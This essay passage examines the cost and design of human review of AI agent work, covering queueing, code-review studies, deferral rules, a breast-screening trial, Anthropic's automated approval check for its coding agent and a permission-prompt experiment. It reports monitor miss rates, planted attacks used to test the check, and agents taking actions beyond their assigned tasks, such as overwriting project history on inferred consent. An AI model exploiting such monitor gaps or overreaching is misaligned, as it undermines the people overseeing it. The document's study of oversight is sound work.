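Most of these assumptions fail in real queues. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average at 18 requests an hour would be 16.5 minutes instead of 30. If the clerk started each morning with an empty queue, one day at 19 an hour would be too short for the average to reach an hour. Breaks and sudden bursts of requests, however, make waits longer. In all these cases, waits still rise steeply near full capacity, and that pattern matters more than the exact figures.

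The shop's 500 requests need 25 hours of proper review a day, but three clerks supply only 24, so the backlog grows by 20 requests a day and reaches 100 after five days. With a fourth clerk, and the same assumptions about randomness, a request would wait about two minutes for a free clerk and get a decision about five minutes after it arrived. The four clerks would have no refunds to review for seven of their 32 paid hours. That spare time keeps the queue short, though a manager who looked only at working time would see it as waste.

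Skimming also shortens a queue, and it adds no recorded expense. Suppose a single clerk who receives 19 requests an hour cuts her reviews from three minutes to two. She can now complete 30 an hour, and the average time to a decision falls from 60 minutes to about five and a half. Anyone looking only at the shop's waiting times would see a large improvement, but not that she had stopped opening the receipts. Pressure to shorten a queue therefore also pushes reviewers towards nominal review.

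### The limit that review puts on speed

Suppose a piece of work takes 8 hours to produce and 2 hours to review. If AI makes production ten times faster, the work takes 0.8 hours to produce and still takes 2 to review. The total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, which is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if production took no time, the whole process could be no more than five times faster. The part of a process you don't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

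Waiting lowers the limit further. If the finished work waits 6 hours for a reviewer, the original total is 16 hours, and instant production would make the whole process only twice as fast.

The same numbers can be used to work out staffing when different people produce and review. One producer used to finish one piece in an eight-hour day, and reviewing it took a quarter of a reviewer's day. With production ten times faster, she finishes ten pieces a day, which need 20 hours of review, or two and a half reviewers. A company that buys AI tools for its producers without adding reviewers will soon have the kind of queue described above.

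The limit holds only if every piece of work still gets a review of the same length. AI might shorten reviews by summarising the work or lengthen them by producing more to read. A company can also avoid the limit by reviewing less.

### What one software company did with the extra code

Software is a good place to study these effects because developers record each change and its review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged. The company did not limit staff's use of its AI coding tools.

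By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, though AI didn't necessarily cause all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. That figure is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

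The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
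| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but most of the increase came from approvals without a comment. A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, but the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, which suggests that close reading didn't keep up with volume. Automated reviewers partly made up for this, as the share of changes with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

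After the target was announced, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework doesn't seem to explain the extra time. The comparison relies on the company's own labels for AI-written changes, and the labelled changes may also be harder to review for other reasons.

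Although a third of changes went in without human review, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one didn't rise. Perhaps many of the missing reviews would have caught little. But the reversal rate is a crude measure of quality, because it misses faults that nobody has traced yet and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

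A vendor's figures point to a similar strain on reviewers. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% rise in merged pull requests coincided with a 91% rise in review time and no improvement in overall delivery. The data appear to come from a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so benefits when companies worry about bottlenecks. Review time could have risen either because reviewers spent longer reading or because changes waited longer for review, and a company would need a different remedy for each.

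### Why releases rose less than coding

Developers can merge more code without finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

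| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Their estimates are consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor substitute for missing human effort at the next stage. Even unlimited automation of one stage therefore gives only a limited overall gain, as in the example of 8 hours and 2.

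Code review is one of these human stages, but it can't account for the whole gap between 180% and 30%. Somebody also has to decide what a release should contain, test it, package it and support the people who use it. A team that keeps to a monthly schedule may put more into each release. The estimate for releases also comes from a smaller group, because it excludes developers who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tools. The study infers the bottleneck from the pattern of outputs, without measuring how long reviewers took.

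Some limits lie outside software companies. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they examined and little change in the fourth. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Faster review wouldn't increase the use of apps that people don't want or can't find. The researchers also caution that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so their estimates may not carry over to other fields.

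### What reviewers say about the load

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The typical respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review, which is 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. That covers all code review, so it isn't an estimate of the time AI has added.

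The questions about change come closer to that. Developers who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now:

| Experience | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
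| Review affecting other work | 32% | 21% |

The last four rows are based on only 242 to 317 answers each, because the survey showed different questions to different people. About 9% of the developers invited gave usable answers, and those who find review frustrating may have been more likely to respond. Still, the pattern fits the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers have more to read, feel pressed to read it faster, and say they read it less thoroughly.

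The evidence on interruption is weaker. The difference in the last row of the table wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One interviewee kept hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?" Some interviewees said they now switch between tasks more often, while others regarded switching as a normal part of the job. None of this measures how much work is lost each time a reviewer switches tasks.

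One remedy is to give reviewers AI tools. Of those surveyed about this, 68% thought AI had made their reviews faster and 11% thought it had made them slower. Yet people who used AI for review had at least as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't, and slightly more on one measure. The tools may still help, since the people with the longest queues have the most reason to try them, but the result suggests that providing them is not enough to solve the problem.

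### How often people review AI-written code

If reviewers can't keep up, some code will presumably be merged without their review. Two 2026 studies of public projects seem to disagree about how much.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and a person visibly took part in only 16%. Taken alone, these numbers suggest that people accept AI-written code with little or no review.

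In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to reflect which projects agents contribute to more than leniency towards agents. Duma and colleagues also couldn't count cases where a maintainer read a change and accepted it without leaving a trace of the review.

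About 26% of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone who gives such an instruction is involved but may not have judged the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often projects merged agent-written changes without human review. The share fell from more than half in mid-2025 to almost the level for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, human review became less common as AI-written code spread.

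The two trends can both be real. The company had set a target for output and began approving some changes automatically, while open-source maintainers may have become more wary of agents after their early enthusiasm. But part of the open-source trend depends on what counts as review. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work. Counting her as the author seems better for judging whether someone uninvolved in the change has checked it, although she may have read the code more carefully than a hurried colleague would.

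Other work gives some support to the more worrying view. *On Autopilot?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than even core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people at leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. A count of reviewed changes would miss that decline, because a 2,000-line change with one comment counts the same as a 20-line change with one comment.

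### What review costs in money

Suppose each of the shop's clerks costs $30 an hour, an invented figure that includes overheads. Four clerks working eight hours cost $960 a day, or $1.92 per request.

Whether review is worth that cost depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. In the earlier example of $846 overpayments, reviewing an agent with a 2% error rate saved about $4,590 a day after subtracting the cost of false overrides, well above the $960 a day the shop spends on clerks. If the agent made only two such mistakes a day and nothing else changed, the net saving would fall to about $520. Review would then cost $440 a day more than it saved, before counting the time customers spend waiting. The shop might still want review for trust or legal reasons, but the savings on errors would no longer justify it.

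In software development, careful human review of a large change can still cost several times as much as the AI that wrote it, even though spending on AI has risen. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code grew from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Developers averaged about 44 pull requests each that April, so the AI cost roughly $19 per pull request. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, a figure assumed for illustration, $19 covers less than 12 minutes of review.

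Outside software, human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI agent, according to a figure attributed to the consultancy McKinsey. If that is right, even a free model would cut those costs by no more than 30%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by at least 35%. But this is a single case, and variable costs exclude what the bank spent on building the agent.

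Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among Claude Code users who work without routine permission prompts than among those who keep them. If the prompts caused the whole difference, they would be reducing output by about a fifth. The real effect is probably smaller because users chose their own mode, and those who turn prompts off may already work faster, use agents more heavily, or have simpler tasks that need less supervision.

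Even if a 25% gain is real, it might not be a gain for the whole company. Each extra pull request needs a reviewer unless the company doesn't require review, so a programmer who no longer has to stop for prompts may save her own time but lengthen the review queue for her colleagues.

### When delay is useful

Slowing a system down can be a reason to have a person in the loop, and it is one of the roles in the earlier list by Crootof and colleagues. An error that nobody could see at approval may become obvious an hour later, and somebody can still cancel the action if it hasn't happened yet.

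Suppose the shop waits 24 hours before it pays any refund. One day a fault makes the agent approve excessive refunds for 20 customers. The auditor, who checks a 5% sample each day, has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. If she does, the shop can search for similar cases and stop all 20 payments. Without the delay, the money would already be gone, and she could only prevent the next day's mistakes. The delay takes no extra time from the clerks, but it makes every customer with a correct refund wait a day.

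Delay helps only if new information arrives and somebody acts on it while the action can still be canceled. The $940 lamp refund would still go out after 24 hours unless an auditor or a software check caught it. Delaying the mistaken refusal would make things worse, because the customer is the person most likely to notice the error, and she can't complain until she receives the refusal.

Time in a queue is a poor substitute for a planned delay. A queue is longest when the shop is busy, which may have nothing to do with risk, and it delays safe and dangerous cases alike. A planned delay can apply only to large payments or to a new kind of request, and the shop can tell customers in advance how long it will last. Sometimes the shop can get the same protection without making anyone wait. If an agent moves deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, the user sees the result at once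 and can still recover the files.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter delay for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. Work that passed would not have to stop. The auditors would examine only a sample. If staff failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand 5% of it, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. With meetings of up to 90 minutes, those 90 audits would take at most 135 hours of questioning, plus the auditors' preparation.

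## How to choose which cases a person reviews

Reviewing all 500 refund requests costs the shop $960 a day, which is more than review saves when the agent makes only two mistakes. But the shop could review only the requests where a mistake is likely or would be expensive. To pick them, it has to compare the cost of a review with the average loss it prevents.

### The review threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision on a case is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong decision takes effect, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *k* the cost of a review. A review prevents an average loss of *p* × *L* × *c*, so the basic rule is:

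review a case if *pLc* > *k*, or in other words if *p* > *k* / (*cL*)

The shop pays about $2 per review. If its clerks catch 60% of errors, the thresholds are:

| Loss if the decision is wrong | Review if the probability of error is above |
|---|---|
| $20 | 16.7% |
| $200 | 1.7% |
| $2,000 | 0.17% |

Decisions that could lose $2,000 are worth reviewing even if the agent gets only one in 500 of them wrong, but those that could lose $20 are worth reviewing only if it gets at least one in six wrong.

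Review can also delay correct decisions and spoil some of them. Let *D* be the cost of the delay, *f* the false override rate and *M* the loss from a false override. The rule becomes:

review a case if *pLc* > *k* + *D* + (1 − *p*)*fM*

This applies the earlier break-even comparison to a single case and adds the costs of review. If a delay costs $0.50 and clerks wrongly change 2% of correct decisions at a cost of $50 each, the break-even threshold rises from 1.7% to 2.9% for a $200 loss and from 0.17% to 0.29% for a $2,000 loss.

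If waiting for a review would do more harm than the review could prevent, the system should act without waiting, however likely it is to be wrong. A bank should therefore usually block a card that looks stolen and have somebody check afterwards. The harm from delay also depends on how busy the reviewers are. When the shop's clerks are close to full capacity, each extra case makes every later customer wait longer, so the shop should raise its threshold for review.

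A company that can't yet estimate probabilities can start by sorting actions by type. AWS suggests a baseline in which agents read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. It also tells companies to adjust these tiers when their records suggest that reviewers are tired.

### When the person might be wrong too

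The idea of a threshold comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, correct readings and *rejections*, in which the machine declines to name a character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. In its simplest form, the rule is to reject a case when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a rejection costs $2 and an error costs $200, the threshold is 1%. The shop's threshold is higher because its clerks miss 40% of errors. It would also be 1% if they caught them all.

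A fixed penalty per rejection doesn't account for how good the person is at each case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which a model learns both to make decisions and to judge which ones to hand to a particular decision-maker. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. Chow's approach would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

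Suppose the clerk decides each case handed to her from scratch and gets a share *h* of them wrong. Handing over a case is worthwhile if the agent's chance of being wrong, *p*, is greater than *h* + *k*/*L*. If the loss *L* is $200 and the review cost *k* is $2, the agent's chance of being wrong must exceed hers by more than one percentage point. If the agent is wrong about 10% of blurred photos and 10% of foreign receipts, a confidence threshold treats the two groups alike. But if the clerk is wrong about 3% of the photos and 15% of the receipts, the shop should send her only the photos.

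If *h* is the same for every case, only the agent's own uncertainty matters, so Madras and colleagues call the older approach a special case of theirs. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) makes the same comparison but leaves out the charge for review, so the model defers only when its expected error is higher than the expert's. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes extensions to several experts with different abilities and costs. The shop might use one to choose between a clerk and a fraud specialist.

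Madras and colleagues found that deferring improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. However, they used simulated decision-makers whose behaviour didn't change with workload. A real clerk may do worse as the queue grows, and the shop would have to keep measuring her accuracy on each kind of case.

### Why less review can catch more

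Suppose that 10 of the day's 500 refund decisions are wrong, and the shop has one clerk. If she reviews them all, she has less than a minute for each and catches 15% of the errors. If she reviews only the 50 that look riskiest, she has nearly ten minutes for each and catches 60%. The riskiest 50 contain 6 of the errors, and she wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions either way. (All of these numbers are invented.)

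| | Review all 500 | Review the riskiest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the cases she sees | 10 | 6 |
| Errors she corrects, on average | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Correct decisions she spoils, on average | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| Errors left at the end of the day | 18.3 | 7.3 |

The reviewer corrects more than twice as many errors by looking at a tenth of the cases, even though four errors go out without her seeing them.

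Whether selective review catches more errors depends on how well the ranking finds them and how much more carefully she checks each case. At a 60% catch rate, the 50 cases she reviews must contain more than 2.5 of the ten errors. If they contain six, her catch rate must be above 25%. A random 50 would contain only one error on average, so at a 60% catch rate she would catch an average of 0.6 errors.

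Selective review may not raise the reviewer's catch rate. She has more time for each case but may not use it, and the cases that look risky may also be the hardest for her to judge. If she caught only 20% of the errors in those cases, selective review would catch 1.2 errors, fewer than skimming all 500 cases.

### What can break the rule

The agent's confidence may not match how often it is right. Suppose it reports a 1% chance of error on each of 1,000 requests but gets 50 of them wrong. If an error loses $200, a review would save $1.20 on average at the reported rate. That is less than the $2 a review costs, so the shop skips it. At the actual error rate of 5%, the review would save $6.

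*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. The shop could set one threshold for payments and another for refusals, basing both on its records of actual errors.

If the agent escalates only the cases it is unsure about, the clerk also never sees the agent's confident errors. A good forgery looks to the agent like an ordinary receipt, so it gets through. Yan measured how much this kind of escalation helps in software that labels an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete files. In a simulated ban on each type of action, wrong labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced this only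 to 11%, and raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools had a confidence score low enough to trigger a check.

Some triggers should therefore not depend on the agent's confidence. The shop could escalate every refund above a set amount, or every receipt from a retailer it hasn't seen before.

The rule also leads to bad choices if the company leaves out other people's losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a valid $200 claim, the shop keeps the $200 and may spend only $10 on the complaint. If *L* is $10, the shop will review refusals only when the probability of error is above 33%. If it also counts the customer's $200, the threshold falls to about 1.6%. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore check payments but let through refusals that could harm its customers. This is one reason some laws require human involvement whatever it costs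 the company.

### Random samples and planted errors

The shop needs to measure *p* and *c* before it can rely on the rule. It can learn little about the cases the clerk never saw from those she reviewed because they looked risky, so somebody has to check a random sample of the unseen cases.

Suppose the shop reviews the riskiest 50 requests each day and rechecks a random 25 of the other 450. At $2 each, the sample costs $50 a day. If the 450 include four errors and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, the sample finds about one error every eight days. At $200 per error, that doesn't cover the cost of sampling. The threshold would rule out sampling because it is based only on the errors that a review corrects, but sampling is worthwhile because the shop also learns about its threshold.

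If 1,000 rechecks over 40 days found 30 errors, the measured rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%. The whole interval is above the 1.7% threshold for a $200 loss, so the shop should review more of these requests. If the auditor misses errors too, the true rate is higher. She should decide each case without seeing the agent's answer, so that she doesn't miss the same errors for the same reason.

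To measure the catch rate, the shop can plant errors. It takes a request with a known right answer, puts a wrong decision on the clerk's screen, and records what she does. The software must block the planted decision from taking effect, as the software did in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The shop can measure false overrides in the same way, by planting correct decisions that look odd.

If the clerk caught 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate would be 60%, with an interval of about 45% to 74%. Across that interval, the basic threshold for a $200 loss varies only from about 1.4% to 2.2%. The shop can therefore set a sensible threshold with a rough estimate, provided the test resembles the real work.

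Testing the reviewer with planted errors is difficult. Five planted errors a day among 50 reviewed cases would nearly double the number of errors she sees, and people find errors more easily when errors are more common. One a day would distort her work less, but the test would take 50 days. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A test made up of $940 refunds for $94 lamps would show that she can spot a misplaced decimal point, but not whether she opens the receipts.

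### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The best test of risk-based review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked:

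1. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores from 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to read the scan first and then turn on the marks.
4. Radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

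Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group scored 10.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row, on *interval cancers*, matters because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the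 new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that standard. But the reduction wasn't statistically significant, so Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the result when it announces "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI (80.5% vs 73.8%). Most of that rise came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 may be cancers that the next screening would have caught in time, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes the second possibility less worrying.

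The trial doesn't show that moving the second reader led to more cancers being found, because the AI group's radiologists also had the marks and the risk scores. The researchers showed them the scores hoping they would be less inclined to recall women with low scores and would look harder at scans with high ones, where cancer is more common. But the radiologists didn't simply follow the system. It flagged about 1% of scans as extremely high-risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them.

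The MASAI result supports giving low-risk cases less review, but it is weaker support for giving them none, since at least one radiologist read every scan. Low scores can also be wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, found that the newer version of a scoring system gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found but only 44.5% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the scans with an interval cancer would have had a single reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, even to a second reader.

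MASAI also took place in one region with 16 radiologists and one AI product. Clinics elsewhere, particularly those that recall far more women than Swedish ones do, may get different results.

### Automated approval in coding agents

Software can also do the first review itself and send very few cases to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent. It sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

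- **Harmless actions**, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules.
- **Edits to files inside the project** also run without a check, because programmers can review and reverse them later.
- **Everything else**, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to an automated check.

The check has two stages. A model first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. At both stages, the model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

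When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
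| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. False alarms do fairly little harm here because the agent usually finds another way without interrupting anybody, so *M* in the threshold is small. That seems to favour a stricter check, but hundreds of extra blocks would slow the agent down and could make it return to a person far more often.

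The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, and the confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Returning control to a person doesn't prevent these confident errors, because it happens only after repeated blocks. A dangerous action that the check approves the first time never reaches the user.

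Planted errors can test both human and automated reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the automated reviewer. Apollo kept other attacks secret for a second test. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The secret set matters because a reviewer can get better at catching the attacks it was tuned on without getting better at catching new ones.

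Anthropic says automated approval is a big improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with automated approval. It repeated that advice when it made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In an update dated 22 October, it announced that the default would extend to most of its Claude apps on those plans. The default makes the advice harder to follow, because users now have to recognise when the stakes are high enough to switch back.

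### Case-by-case approval, automatic sorting and user-written rules

Yan's August 2026 experiment with a simulated assistant compared three ways of deciding which actions a person sees. One group approved every action, another wrote their own rules, and in the third a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the person. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

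| | Approve every action | Automatic sorting | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most legitimate work went ahead in all three groups. People who approved every action let 94.1% of the necessary actions run, compared with 96.9% under automatic sorting. Completion also stayed high with user-written rules.

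The automatic sorting was nearly ideal. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the person and let eight of the eleven necessary ones run without review. People therefore saw ten prompts, seven of them for actions they should have refused, but they blocked no more of those seven than people who saw all 18 prompts. In the example of the riskiest 50 refunds, the clerk's catch rate rose from 15% to 60% when she had fewer cases to review. There was no such rise here, perhaps because 18 short decisions weren't enough to tire anybody. The experiment tests whether a better selection makes people more careful, but not whether it prevents fatigue over a long day.

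User-written rules did worst, mainly because they settled so little. As Yan reports, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreaching actions in total:

- The rules blocked 31 and let 15 run.
- The other 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66.

The difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automatic sorting didn't. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

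The categories caused part of the problem. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride that the assigned task required and the lounge pass that it didn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have worked. But this doesn't explain the rules about private information, because every action in that category was an overreach and "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", probably because they didn't know which requests were coming.

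Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules, based on the recipient or the amount, for users to confirm. The shop has an advantage over these participants because it can look at thousands of past refunds before it writes any rules. The earlier rule allowing refunds of up to $50 settles most small cases in advance, whereas a rule to "ask about refunds" sends all 500 back to the clerk.
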